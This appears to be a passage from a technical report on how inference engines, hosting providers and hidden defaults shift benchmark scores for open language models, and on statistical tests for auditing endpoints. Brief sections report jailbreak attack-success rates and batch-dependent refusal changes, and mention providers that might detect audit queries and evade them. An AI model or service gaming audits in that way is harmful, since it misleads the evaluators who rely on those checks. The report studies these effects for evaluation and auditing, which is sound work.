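A spread also makes ordinary noise look large because it compares only the highest and lowest scores. If chance alone scattered six scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest and lowest would differ by about 5 points on average. Noise of that size is realistic for GPQA, where vLLM's score for Qwen3 Thinking 30B had a standard deviation of 2.6 points over twelve runs with greedy decoding. The GPQA spreads are therefore weak evidence that any engine is better or worse than another.

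The 16.6-point spread held in other setups too, staying between 16.3 and 17.2 points when the researchers changed the graphics chip, processed four requests together on the engines that support batching, or sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

### Hidden defaults

The two Ollama defaults described earlier, the extra start-of-text marker and the repetition penalty, cause the largest drops. LMDeploy also adds the extra marker, but only for DeepSeek. Pape and colleagues removed one default at a time and reran GSM8K.

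| Engine and change | Model | Before | After | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, no extra marker | Llama 3.1 8B | 74.3 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Ollama, no extra marker | DeepSeek R1 7B | 61.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Ollama, no repetition penalty | Llama 3.1 8B | 74.3 | 76.0 | 84.2 |
| Ollama, no repetition penalty | DeepSeek R1 7B | 61.9 | 73.5 | 78.5 |
| LMDeploy, no extra marker | DeepSeek R1 7B | 73.5 | 78.2 | 78.5 |

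The gains from the two Ollama fixes for DeepSeek add up to 19 points, more than the 16.6 points the model had lost, so the two faults probably overlap. With Ollama excluded, DeepSeek's scores still had a spread of 4.9 points, and the LMDeploy fix removes nearly all of it.

Qwen3 4B was unaffected. Its template has no start-of-text marker, and turning off the penalty left its GSM8K score at 90.8%. Its lead over DeepSeek on GSM8K therefore grew from 12.4 points in the reference software to 28.9 on Ollama, even though Ollama ran both models on the same engine with the same settings.

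Other defaults differ too. Masoudian and colleagues compared five pieces of inference software and found that the default output limit was 16 tokens in vLLM, 20 in Hugging Face's software and unlimited in Ollama. The default temperature for Llama-3.2-1B was 1.0, 0.6 and 0.8 respectively. They measured how much scores varied across the five with every setting at its default, then again with greedy decoding and a common output limit. The variance in the second test was 39% of the variance in the first. They attribute that 39% to the software itself and the rest to sampling and default settings.

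Some of the 39% may also come from differences in default settings. The greedy runs fixed the temperature and the output limit, but their published settings do not include the repetition penalty. Hugging Face's software takes a penalty of 1.1 from Qwen2.5-1.5B's configuration file, while vLLM applies none by default. Neither applies a penalty to Llama or Gemma. This matches the earlier result that switching to vLLM changed Qwen's scores but not Llama's or Gemma's. Masoudian and colleagues attribute that result to vLLM's arithmetic, but a mismatched penalty would explain it better.

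### Does the order of the models survive?

Running Pape and colleagues' models on four benchmarks with each of five inference engines gives 20 rankings. In 19 of them, the models are in the same order as with the reference software.

The exception is GPQA on LMDeploy, where the ranking of the two models reverses. In the reference software, Qwen3 4B answered 71 of the 198 questions correctly and DeepSeek answered 66. On LMDeploy, DeepSeek answered 71 and Qwen3 4B answered 70. The reversal depended on how LMDeploy breaks exact ties between tokens. After the researchers patched LMDeploy to break ties as PyTorch does, DeepSeek fell to 64 correct answers and Qwen3 4B to 69, so Qwen3 4B was ahead again.

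This offers limited reassurance because the five models' scores are far apart. Their GPQA scores in the reference software range from 24.7% to 71.7%, and the closest pair is 2.5 points apart. The experiment cannot show what would happen to two leading models separated by half a point.

Each of those rankings runs all five models on one program, whereas the evaluators in this report's opening example each used their own. With the published scores, we can test whether choosing any of the six programs separately for each model could reverse the order. Ten pairs of models on four benchmarks give 40 comparisons, and only two of them can be reversed this way. One is the GPQA pair above. The other is Llama 3.1 8B against DeepSeek on GSM8K, where Llama leads by 5.8 points when both run on the reference software but trails by 4.2 if it runs on Ollama and DeepSeek stays on the reference. Without Ollama,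 only the GPQA pair can be reversed.

### Drift that remains after the settings match

Inference engines with identical settings still produce slightly different numbers because they group additions differently. Llama.cpp and Ollama also keep running totals in FP32, where others use FP16. Pape and colleagues compared the engines' internal values layer by layer and found that small differences built up through the model, with no single faulty layer, until they changed which token ranked first.

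The researchers then turned off speed features one at a time, including prefix caching and CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of operations on the graphics chip and replay it as a unit. On GSM8K, none of these changes moved a score by more than 1.1 points. On GPQA, the largest change was 3.5 points, or seven questions. Some scores rose and others fell, with no pattern by engine or model.

*Same Request, Different Answer* examines prefix caching more closely, using agent tasks, where the engine can reuse the most text. In each of 80 tasks, a model called tools over several turns, making about ten requests. The researchers used greedy decoding and sent one request at a time, so neither sampling nor batching could affect the output. With the cache off, two runs of the same workload matched in every token for all ten combinations of model, engine and precision.

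The model often took different steps in a task when the cache was on. The main experiment ran Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp in ten random task orders and counted the tasks in which the cached run differed at any point from the recomputed run.

| Build | Tasks that differed |
|---|---|
| F16 | 37.4% |
| Q8_0 | 59.5% |
| Q4_K_M | 82.5% |
| Q3_K_M | 77.1% |

Quantization could raise the share of tasks that the cache changes by creating more near-ties between tokens or by making the cache disturb the scores more. From 16 to 3 bits, near-ties became only about 1.2 times as common, while the disturbance grew 4.9-fold. The researchers then expanded the 4-bit weights back into a 16-bit file, which keeps the rounded values but makes llama.cpp use its 16-bit code. The share of tasks that differed fell to 33.4%, about the same as for the original 16-bit model. Most of the increase therefore comes from how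 llama.cpp computes with 4-bit weights, and other engines may behave differently. On vLLM, which the study tested only at 16 bits, the cache changed 62.5% of tasks for Qwen2.5-7B and 53.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

A different path does not necessarily lead to a worse result. The models solved too few of the agent tasks to show whether caching affected success, so the study measured its effect on GSM8K instead. In 1,300 paired answers across five builds, caching made 13 wrong answers right and 7 right answers wrong. The net gain was 0.46 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +1.15. The study reports that it did not reproduce the one-directional bias in accuracy that Chodavarapu and Xu had found with cached decoding.

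The first count of changed marks was about four times too high. The marking program accepted only the requested answer format, and on the uncached runs it rejected 13–37% of responses for formatting alone.

### Engines, batches and refusals

Pape and colleagues also ran two of their models on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 2.0% on every engine. DeepSeek's ranged from 42.9% on Ollama to 51.8% on vLLM, a spread of 8.9 points, or 4.7 without Ollama. DeepSeek therefore looked safest on Ollama, where it also scored worst at mathematics. The defaults that hurt its reasoning likely also spoiled some of its harmful answers, though the experiment does not test this.

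Batching is a smaller concern. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, varied the number of requests processed together for three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. This changed 0.51% of the labels on safety questions and 0.14% of those on capability questions, so at first it seemed to affect safety more.

Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases and judged that only 17 were real changes in behavior. In the others, the automatic scorer had reacted to differences such as a reworded refusal. The corrected safety rate is about 0.16%, close to the rate for capability questions. Only one person reviewed the cases, so the exact figure is uncertain.

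A larger test on 15 models also found that safety answers were not especially prone to change, with 0.94 safety changes for every capability change. The rate of change ranged from zero to 2.39% across models and was highest in models whose wording changed most between batch sizes. Of the answers that changed, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. In a third experiment, which varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of the 31 changes went toward compliance, but the experiment detected no overall effect and could have missed one of up to 4.7 points. These effects are small compared with the drops of 20 to 68 points that Kadadekar's earlier audit found in some quantized builds.

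### Shift or instability?

An inference engine can change a score in two ways, which call for different remedies. A systematic shift moves scores in one direction, as Ollama's hidden defaults do, and so biases any comparison with a model tested on another engine. Instability changes individual answers in both directions, which increases the error on every score but doesn't bias the average.

Evaluators can tell which one is responsible by comparing the net change with the square root of the number of changed answers, as they would for churn from quantization.

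| GSM8K comparison | Changed answers | Net change in correct answers | Typical net change by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 7B, Ollama against reference | about 361 | −219 | at most 19 |
| Prefix cache on against off | 20 | +6 | 4.5 |

The first row counts every question on which the final answer differed, including wrong answers replaced by other wrong answers, so 19 is an upper limit, and a net loss of 219 far exceeds it. The second row counts only changes in correctness, and chance would often produce a net gain of 6.

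Adding questions to a test averages out instability, but an extra start-of-text marker that lowers a model's score by 8 points will lower it by about 8 points on a test of any length.

Repeating the test can also mislead, because the variation between seeds understates the error of a comparison between engines. In Pape and colleagues' results, most scores were identical over twelve seeds because greedy decoding on a fixed setup repeats the same roundings each time. A harmless change, such as turning off the cache, would have produced a different but equally valid score.

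### Making the software repeat itself

Some engines offer modes that remove the instability, such as vLLM's batch-invariant mode and SGLang's deterministic mode. A kernel is a routine that carries out one operation on the graphics chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Kadadekar reran 55 answers whose scores had changed with batch size. With vLLM's standard kernels, 22 of the scores changed again, and with the batch-invariant kernels none did.

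These modes work better for some models than others. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the same text through each engine while varying the batch, the size of the pieces in which the engine read the prompt, and its use of the cache. The table shows how often the raw next-token scores matched bit for bit, over 784 comparisons per model. FlashAttention and Triton are two sets of kernels for the model's attention step.

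| Engine and mode | Llama3.1-8B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 36% | 10% |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention | 100% | 27% |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 100% | 57% |
| SGLang, default | 34% | 17% |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention | 100% | 37% |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 51% | 43% |
| Vosti | 100% | 100% |

One cause of the Gemma mismatches is that FlashAttention's method of computing attention depends partly on the longest text in the batch, so one user's request can alter the arithmetic for another's. Vosti, the researchers' own engine, fixes these choices in advance, and they used computer-checked proofs to verify that its results do not depend on scheduling or caching. Matching every bit is a much stricter requirement than giving the same answer, and most of the mismatches in the table would probably not change any tokens.

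Estimates of how much deterministic inference slows serving vary widely. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the engine's total speed fell by 56%. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its deterministic kernels added only about 1.8% more delay on one family of Nvidia chips. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast kernels and controls the shape of each batch, which gave 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels. Vosti generates text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but is slower than vLLM's default. These figures come from different models and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

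Running one request at a time on a private machine is a simpler remedy, but it also requires turning off prefix caching. In the caching study, turning it off made each request about three times slower (0.87 seconds instead of 0.29).

Determinism removes variation between runs but not systematic shifts in the score. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would be deterministic. DeepSeek's GSM8K score on Ollama was identical in all twelve runs but 16.6 points too low.

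### Few papers name the engine

Readers often cannot check for such a shift because researchers seldom say enough about their software. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines in January 2026, about 61% of which users run on their own machines. They then collected more than 35,000 papers published between 2023 and 2025 at five leading machine learning and language conferences. They used a language model to pick out the 9,018 papers whose researchers had run open-weight text models themselves, and checked samples of its decisions by hand.

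Three-quarters of those papers linked to code. The researchers could check only the links to GitHub, which covered 6,098 repositories. Of these, 460 were empty, deleted or held no code, and another 1,778 had no file listing the software they needed. That leaves 3,860 papers, 43% of the total, with a software list, and some of those lists omit version numbers. Of the 2,257 papers without code, 36% named the engine in the text.

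## Do different providers of the same model give the same scores?

Most providers of an open-weight model score within a few percent of a well-run copy, but some score a fifth or a third lower. A provider can also serve one model well and another badly.

In August 2025 Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b at eleven hosts on the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). It requested high reasoning effort and ran the exam 32 times at each host. Simon Willison's *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (2025) gives the median scores from the first results and from 20 August, after some hosts had made fixes.

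| Host | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together AI | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | – |
| Google Vertex | – | 83.3 |

A score of 93.3% is 28 of 30 problems right, and Azure's 80% is 24. A Microsoft employee traced Azure's result to an old version of vLLM that did not apply the reasoning setting, so every request ran at medium effort. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed copies of open models, and the compression probably explains its score, although the company advertises that the copies keep the original accuracy. Amazon's drop from 83.3% to 80% is one problem and could easily be chance.

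In early August, gpt-oss-120b scored 13 points too low on Azure because of outdated software. Hosts have since fixed many such faults, but in late November 2026 the best and worst of 15 endpoints for the model still had very different scores.

### What goes wrong at an endpoint

To find out why scores differ between providers, Epoch AI ran open models on GPQA Diamond through a range of them. It tested gpt-oss-120b at three reasoning levels, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2, averaging four runs for each score. Every model's score varied with the provider, some much more than others. Small gaps are weak evidence of a difference between providers, because Epoch AI saw scores on these 198 questions vary by about six points even when the setup stayed the same. The faults it found in the responses are better evidence that providers differ.

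| Fault | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| The provider rejected requests for exceeding a rate limit | Mostly GLM-4.6 through the router OpenRouter, at six providers |
| Answers came back empty or incomplete, although they had not reached the token limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks through OpenRouter |
| The real token limit was lower than the advertised one | SiliconFlow, Friendli, Cerebras |
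| The advertised limit was too low for the test | Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras, for gpt-oss-120b |
| The reasoning setting got lost on the way | Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter |
| The answer took longer than ten minutes | A few responses |
| The model repeated itself until it hit the limit | Rare |

Only the last fault could plausibly come from the weights, and it could also come from the software. Providers did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the established Qwen3. Epoch AI says new releases often arrive with bugs that providers later fix. But benchmark organizations want to test a model as soon as it comes out, when its endpoints are least reliable.

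A model's score can depend on the interface used to reach it, even with the same provider. Most services accept requests in a common format that OpenAI introduced, and many also have their own format. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between the two formats on tau-bench, a test in which a model acts as a customer-service agent. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on a coding benchmark from its newer interface.

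### Should an error count as a wrong answer?

Epoch AI counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers in this experiment, but not on its public leaderboard. This choice can change scores a lot. According to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, in November 2026 DeepInfra's endpoint returned an error, a rate limit or a timeout for 31.6% of requests in speed tests. In accuracy tests, the answers it did return scored 98% as high as those of a reference copy. If an evaluator sent each question once at that error rate and counted every error as a wrong answer, the endpoint would get about 67% of the reference score (0.98 × 0.684). With three retries, all four attempts would fail only 1% of the time if the errors were independent (0.316⁴), and the endpoint would get about 97% of the reference score. Rate limits tend to come in bursts, so the true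 score with retries would probably be between the two.

The first rule suits a company choosing an endpoint, and the second suits a researcher studying the model. A leaderboard that mixes the two rules would penalize models whose providers were busy on the day of the test.

### Scoring an endpoint against a reference copy

A benchmark score alone doesn't show whether an endpoint performs worse than its model can. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index on 4 August 2026 to measure any shortfall. The company gives the same questions to every endpoint and to its reference deployment, the self-hosted copy mentioned earlier, and reports each endpoint's score as a percentage of the reference score.

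The index has three parts. The current version, 1.1, uses the following tests, as Artificial Analysis describes in its methodology.

| Subset | Task | Questions | Runs | Faults that lower the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4-500 | Calling tools correctly | 500 | 3 | Badly parsed or formatted tool calls |
| HLE-250 | Hard academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 250 | 10 | Low token limits, reduced reasoning, quantization |
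| AA-LCR-25 | Reasoning over about 100,000 tokens of documents | 25 | 25 | Small context windows, shortened inputs, empty answers |

The company divides the endpoint's score on each subset by the reference's score and averages the three ratios:

index = 100 × (E₁/R₁ + E₂/R₂ + E₃/R₃) / 3

At launch, some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% on the tool-calling subset, compared with 37% for the reference, a ratio of 0.59. If such an endpoint matched the reference on the other two subsets, its index would be 86%, so a moderate overall score can hide a serious problem with one kind of task. The index also exaggerates some differences, because the subsets contain a large share of difficult questions and a 15-point drop from a score of 37% counts as a 41% loss. An index of 90% therefore does not mean that a model will lose a tenth of its score on another benchmark.

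Each endpoint runs at the highest reasoning level, output limit and context window it supports. A provider with a low limit therefore gets a low score, which accurately reflects its service but not the model's weights. Low limits were a major cause of the score differences between providers. For GLM-5.2, the endpoints with the tightest output limits scored at most half as high as the reference on HLE-250. The lowest-scoring endpoints for GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b wrote roughly half as many tokens as the reference.

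An endpoint can score higher than the reference, which is just a well-documented copy of the model. DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above the reference for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Amazon Bedrock reached 104% of the reference score for gpt-oss-120b in November. These differences may be due to chance, or the providers' software may handle tool calls better than the reference does.

The company also calculates a 95% confidence interval for each result from how much the scores vary between runs. It labels an endpoint "within range" if the interval includes 100%, but that doesn't prove the endpoint matches the reference, since a noisy test produces wide intervals.

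### Current results

The late November 2026 results for three models come from the gpt-oss-120b page and from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* and *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

| Model | Date | Endpoints scored | Lowest | Highest | Number below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 24 November | 15 | 78% | 104% | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 24 November | 11 | 95% | 101% | 0 |
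| GLM-5.3 | 29 November | 25 | 67% | 99% | 3 |

Most endpoints for gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.3 score close to the reference, but a few score far below it. For gpt-oss-120b, Google Vertex scored 78% and Together AI 81%. Groq, Cerebras and Novita scored between 90% and 93%, and the other ten scored 97% or more. For GLM-5.3, 22 of the 25 endpoints scored between 95% and 99%, and the other three scored 67%, 73% and 77%.

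Neither price nor stated precision identifies the low-scoring endpoints. The GLM-5.3 endpoint that cost the most per task, at $34.52, had the lowest score, 67%. The cheapest, from Multiverse Computing, cost $0.45 and scored 96%. GLM-5.3's developer released the model in FP8, but both FP4 endpoints from the provider Supernova scored 99%. The laboratory studies found that quantization can do great damage, but these results show that a 4-bit label alone is not a reason to expect a low score.

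An evaluator could reasonably exclude endpoints below a cutoff. For GLM-5.3-Flash, Artificial Analysis compares cost and speed only for endpoints with an index of at least 90%. The same cutoff would exclude two of gpt-oss-120b's providers and none of Kimi K3's.

### Using one provider for both models

When an evaluator wants to compare two open models but cannot run either one, sending both to the same provider often doesn't make the comparison fair. The same company then chooses the hardware, software and limits, but its quality varies from model to model. The following figures come from version 1.0 of the index. The gpt-oss-120b figures are from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*, a German version of its provider page dated 5 August 2026, and the GLM-5.2 figures are from its page on that model.

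| Provider | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius | 97% | 100% |
| Parasail | 98% | 98% |
| Novita | 91% | 98% |
| Scaleway | 97% | 75% |
| DeepInfra | 97% | 73% |

If both models would score 60 on some test in their reference deployments, and the index carried over to that test, gpt-oss-120b would score about 58 and GLM-5.2 about 44 on DeepInfra's endpoints. The evaluator would report a false 14-point lead for gpt-oss-120b. On Parasail, the two models would tie. The November results show a similar gap on Together AI, which scored 81% for gpt-oss-120b and 101% for Kimi K3.

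This shift is unequal within a single company. A fairer comparison uses, for each model, an endpoint that tests show is close to that model's reference, even if the two endpoints belong to different companies.

### Testing whether an endpoint runs the released weights

A low score shows that something is wrong with an endpoint but not whether it runs the advertised model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) proposes a four-step statistical test for this. The test needs only the text that the endpoint returns and a reference copy of the model to compare it with.

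1. Choose about 25 prompts, such as passages from Wikipedia for the model to continue. Collect around ten continuations of each prompt from the endpoint and ten from the reference copy, all at a temperature of 1.
2. Compare continuations of the same prompt two at a time. Their similarity is the number of positions where both have the same token, or the same character if the endpoint returns only plain text. Statisticians call a similarity function like this a kernel, and this one is a string kernel.
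3. Combine the similarities into one number, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

   MMD = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the endpoint sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

4. Work out how large an MMD chance alone would produce. In a permutation test, the evaluator mixes the two samples together, deals them into two random groups, recalculates the MMD and repeats this many times. If very few of the random groupings give an MMD as large as the real one, the two sources probably differ.

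If both samples come from the same model, a continuation from the endpoint resembles one from the reference as much as two reference continuations resemble each other, and the MMD is close to zero.

For example, suppose each word is one token. The reference continues a prompt with "The bank opened in 1972" and "The bank opened in London", while the endpoint writes "The bank serves many clients" and "The bank serves many countries". The two reference texts match in four positions, as do the two endpoint texts, but each reference text matches each endpoint text in only two.

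| Grouping | Within first group | Within second group | Between groups | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real samples | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| First reshuffle | 2 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Second reshuffle | 2 | 2 | 3 | −2 |

The real grouping has the largest MMD, but four texts can form two pairs in only three ways, so it would rank first by chance a third of the time. With 250 texts from each source, there are enough possible groupings to distinguish a real difference from chance. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues drew fresh samples from the reference instead of reshuffling, but found that reshuffling gave the same trends.

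### What the test found, and what it misses

Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They treated both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as acceptable and flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed from those of both. Eleven endpoints failed: Perplexity's for all four models, Amazon's for three, Groq's for two, and Fireworks' and Replicate's for one each. Azure, DeepInfra and Together AI passed every test. Liang, a co-author, is a co-founder of Together AI, but according to the paper, no audited provider saw the work before publication. Three tests of one endpoint cost less than two dollars at the most expensive provider and less than two cents at the cheapest.

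The test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, depends on what the endpoint runs instead of the advertised model. The table gives the power when the advertised model is Llama-3.1 8B, the evaluator sees only plain text, and the false-alarm rate is 5%.

| What the endpoint actually runs | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, OLMo 7B or Llama-3 70B | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B at 4 bits | 100% |
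| Llama-3 8B, the previous version | 76% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% |
| Llama-3.1 8B with a hidden watermark in its text | 32% |
| Llama-3.1 8B at 8 bits | 7% |

The test flags 8-bit weights only slightly more often than it raises false alarms, so an endpoint that passes could easily be running them. A passing endpoint is unlikely to be running a different model family or this 4-bit build. Missing 8-bit weights matters little for capability scores, because 8-bit builds score almost the same as 16-bit ones.

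An endpoint can fail the test without giving worse answers. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, the MMD between two sources explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. One of Perplexity's failing endpoints produced less varied text than the reference, which a different sampling setting could also cause. An evaluator who finds a difference still has to run a benchmark to learn whether it affects the score.

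Honest providers of the same model can fail an equality test because of settings such as default system prompts, repetition penalties or limits on which tokens the model can choose. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to tolerate these differences while still catching a provider that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. It assumes that an honest setting shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that are unusual for the advertised model at any temperature. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest endpoints. When one answer in ten came from a substitute, it detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Other tests that allowed for the same honest settings could not detect a substitution of that size with 200 requests.

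A simple formula explains why partial substitution is so hard to find. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the number of requests needed as

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

where ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that one answer from the substitute has a recognizable sign, and δ is the chance of missing it that the auditor will accept. Each request reveals the substitute with probability εq, so m requests all fail to reveal it with probability of about exp(−εqm), and setting this equal to δ gives the formula. If q and δ are both 5%, a provider that replaces every answer takes about 60 requests to catch, and one that replaces a tenth of them takes about 600. The study also concludes that whether an auditor can detect a 4-bit downgrade depends on the model and on the prompts.

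A provider might also recognize audit requests and send only those to the full model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore lists robustness to such evasion among its three criteria for a good audit, along with accuracy and a low number of queries.

### Checks by the model's developer

The developer of an open model can compare providers with its own service. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that the company built its checking tool because its Kimi K2 model performed inconsistently across providers and users had no easy way to find out.

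The verifier focuses on tool calls. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documentation describes one implementation, which sends a provider a fixed set of conversations, each with a list of available tools. It then compares the provider's responses with those recorded from Moonshot's own service, including whether the model called a tool and what the call contained.

Moonshot summarizes the decisions with an F1 score, which here treats the official service's decisions as correct. If the official service calls a tool in 100 conversations, and a provider calls one in 90, of which 80 are the same, then

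F1 = 2 × 80 / (100 + 90) = 0.84

A perfect score would be 1, but Kimi's thinking models run at a temperature of 1.0, so even the official service would not match its own earlier decisions every time. A provider that scores slightly below 1 may therefore be doing nothing wrong.

Moonshot later released a broader Kimi Vendor Verifier with its K2.6 model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many of the odd benchmark scores users complained about came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot responded by enforcing a fixed temperature in its own service. The new verifier first confirms that a provider enforces the right settings, then runs benchmarks that each target a particular weakness. Two test image input, one tests tool calls and another tests full coding tasks. The set also includes AIME 2025 because its long answers expose key-value cache faults and quantization damage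 that short tests miss. The official service averages 98.4% on AIME 2025 over 32 runs. The complete set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

These checks have also found faults in software that many providers share. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer used the K2 verifier to investigate tool calls on that engine. It recommends copies of Kimi K2 with chat templates from after a particular update. Two providers that downloaded the model on different days could therefore have the same weights but different templates, and so different success rates on tool calls. According to Willison, OpenAI also publishes a compatibility test for gpt-oss.

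A developer that checks other providers of its model usually sells access to that model too, so it is grading its competitors against itself. The Endpoint Accuracy Index avoids this conflict of interest because Artificial Analysis runs its own reference. Providers also know which prompts a developer's test uses and could tune their services to them. On the index, all eleven Kimi K3 endpoints scored between 95% and 101%, and Moonshot's own service scored 100%. Moonshot gives providers early access to new models, which may have contributed to this agreement, but no one has tested whether it did.

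### Endpoints that change

A provider can change its software, hardware or settings at any time without changing the model's name. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating a hosted model as a service defined by several properties, including the provider, interface, context limit and time of measurement. Its data cover cost, speed and reliability, but not accuracy. The Endpoint Accuracy Index gives some idea of how accuracy changes, because it has scores for twelve gpt-oss-120b endpoints from both August and November 2026.

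| Endpoint | 5 August (version 1.0) | 24 November (version 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 101% | 104% |
| SambaNova | 98% | 99% |
| Parasail | 98% | 97% |
| CoreWeave | 98% | 100% |
| Nebius | 97% | 102% |
| Scaleway | 97% | 98% |
| DeepInfra | 97% | 98% |
| Azure | 93% | 97% |
| Novita | 91% | 93% |
| Cerebras | 87% | 92% |
| Groq | 86% | 90% |
| Google Vertex | 72% | 78% |

Eleven of the twelve went up, and the average change, including Parasail's small drop, was a rise of almost 3 points. So many companies are unlikely to have improved together by chance, and the test itself had changed. Version 1.1 corrected the answers to two of the 25 long-context questions, introduced a new judge model and ran the long-context questions more often. If these changes lowered the reference's score slightly, every endpoint's percentage would rise. The larger increases, such as those at Google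 Vertex and Cerebras, may include real improvements, but these two sets of results are not enough to distinguish them from the effects of the changed test.

Part of the apparent improvement among gpt-oss-120b providers came from some of the weakest endpoints dropping off the list. Cloudflare, Databricks, Fireworks and a faster DeepInfra endpoint scored between 70% and 89% in August and were absent in November.

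Gao and colleagues' test is a cleaner way to check for drift. An evaluator can save a sample of an endpoint's text and compare later text against it. If the test finds a difference, something about the endpoint has changed, but the evaluator still has to measure the effect on scores.

### Closed models

Outsiders cannot run a reference copy of a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, because the weights are secret. The closest alternative is the developer's own service, which is useful for checking companies that resell access. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's answers with the official service's, using questions at the edge of the model's knowledge. On 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families, it detected all 155 model substitutions that would have saved the reseller money, and it raised no false alarms when comparing an official service with itself.

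This method assumes that the official service works correctly, which isn't always true. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three infrastructure bugs had made Claude's answers worse that summer (summarized in InfoQ, 2025).

| Bug | Models affected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for a different context length | Sonnet 4 | 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August |
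| A faulty setting on Google's TPU chips corrupted the choice of tokens | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August–2 September |
| A compiler bug made the software pick the wrong likely tokens | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

Anthropic serves Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. Two evaluators who tested the same Claude model in the same week could therefore have encountered different problems, or none. The mix of complaints also made it hard for Anthropic to find the causes.

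An ordinary benchmark would probably have missed the first bug. If a model normally gets 80% on GPQA Diamond and misrouted requests get 60%, the average would fall by only 3.2 points even in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted. On 198 questions, chance alone typically moves a score of 80% by almost 3 points. A user whose requests all went to the wrong servers would have seen a much larger drop.

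Developers also change the instructions sent to a closed model. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding tool, Claude Code, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. According to InfoQ (2026), broader tests later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reversed the change on 20 April. Anyone who evaluated either model through Claude Code in those four days would have tested it with the faulty instruction. They could have found this out only by repeating the test later or reading Anthropic's explanation.

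## Should every model get the same prompt, tools and computing resources?

Even when two models run on sound endpoints, the evaluator still has to choose the prompt, the scaffold, and the time and memory each model gets. These can be identical for every model or tuned to suit each one. Identical conditions are better for judging whether one model is stronger than another, while tuned conditions are better for showing what a model can do. But identical settings can also be unfair, because a prompt or time limit that hardly affects one model may lower another's score by tens of points.

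### Identical or tuned?

When every model runs under the same conditions, none can score higher just because it had better tools or more time. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, applies the same limits to all fifteen model configurations. Its time limit for a task is at least 1.5 times what the slowest model would need to read the largest prompts and write its full allowance of output. At 6.9 tokens a second, that model would take about 72 minutes to write an allowance of 30,000 tokens, for example, so the limit would be at least 109 minutes.

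The drawback of a shared setup is that its design may suit some models better than others. In trial runs, *AGIBenchmark* found that even the largest output limits on its original list cut off successful work by models that reason by default, and it raised two limits before starting the real test. The shared context limit also can't exceed the smallest context window in the group, so models with larger windows get no credit for them.

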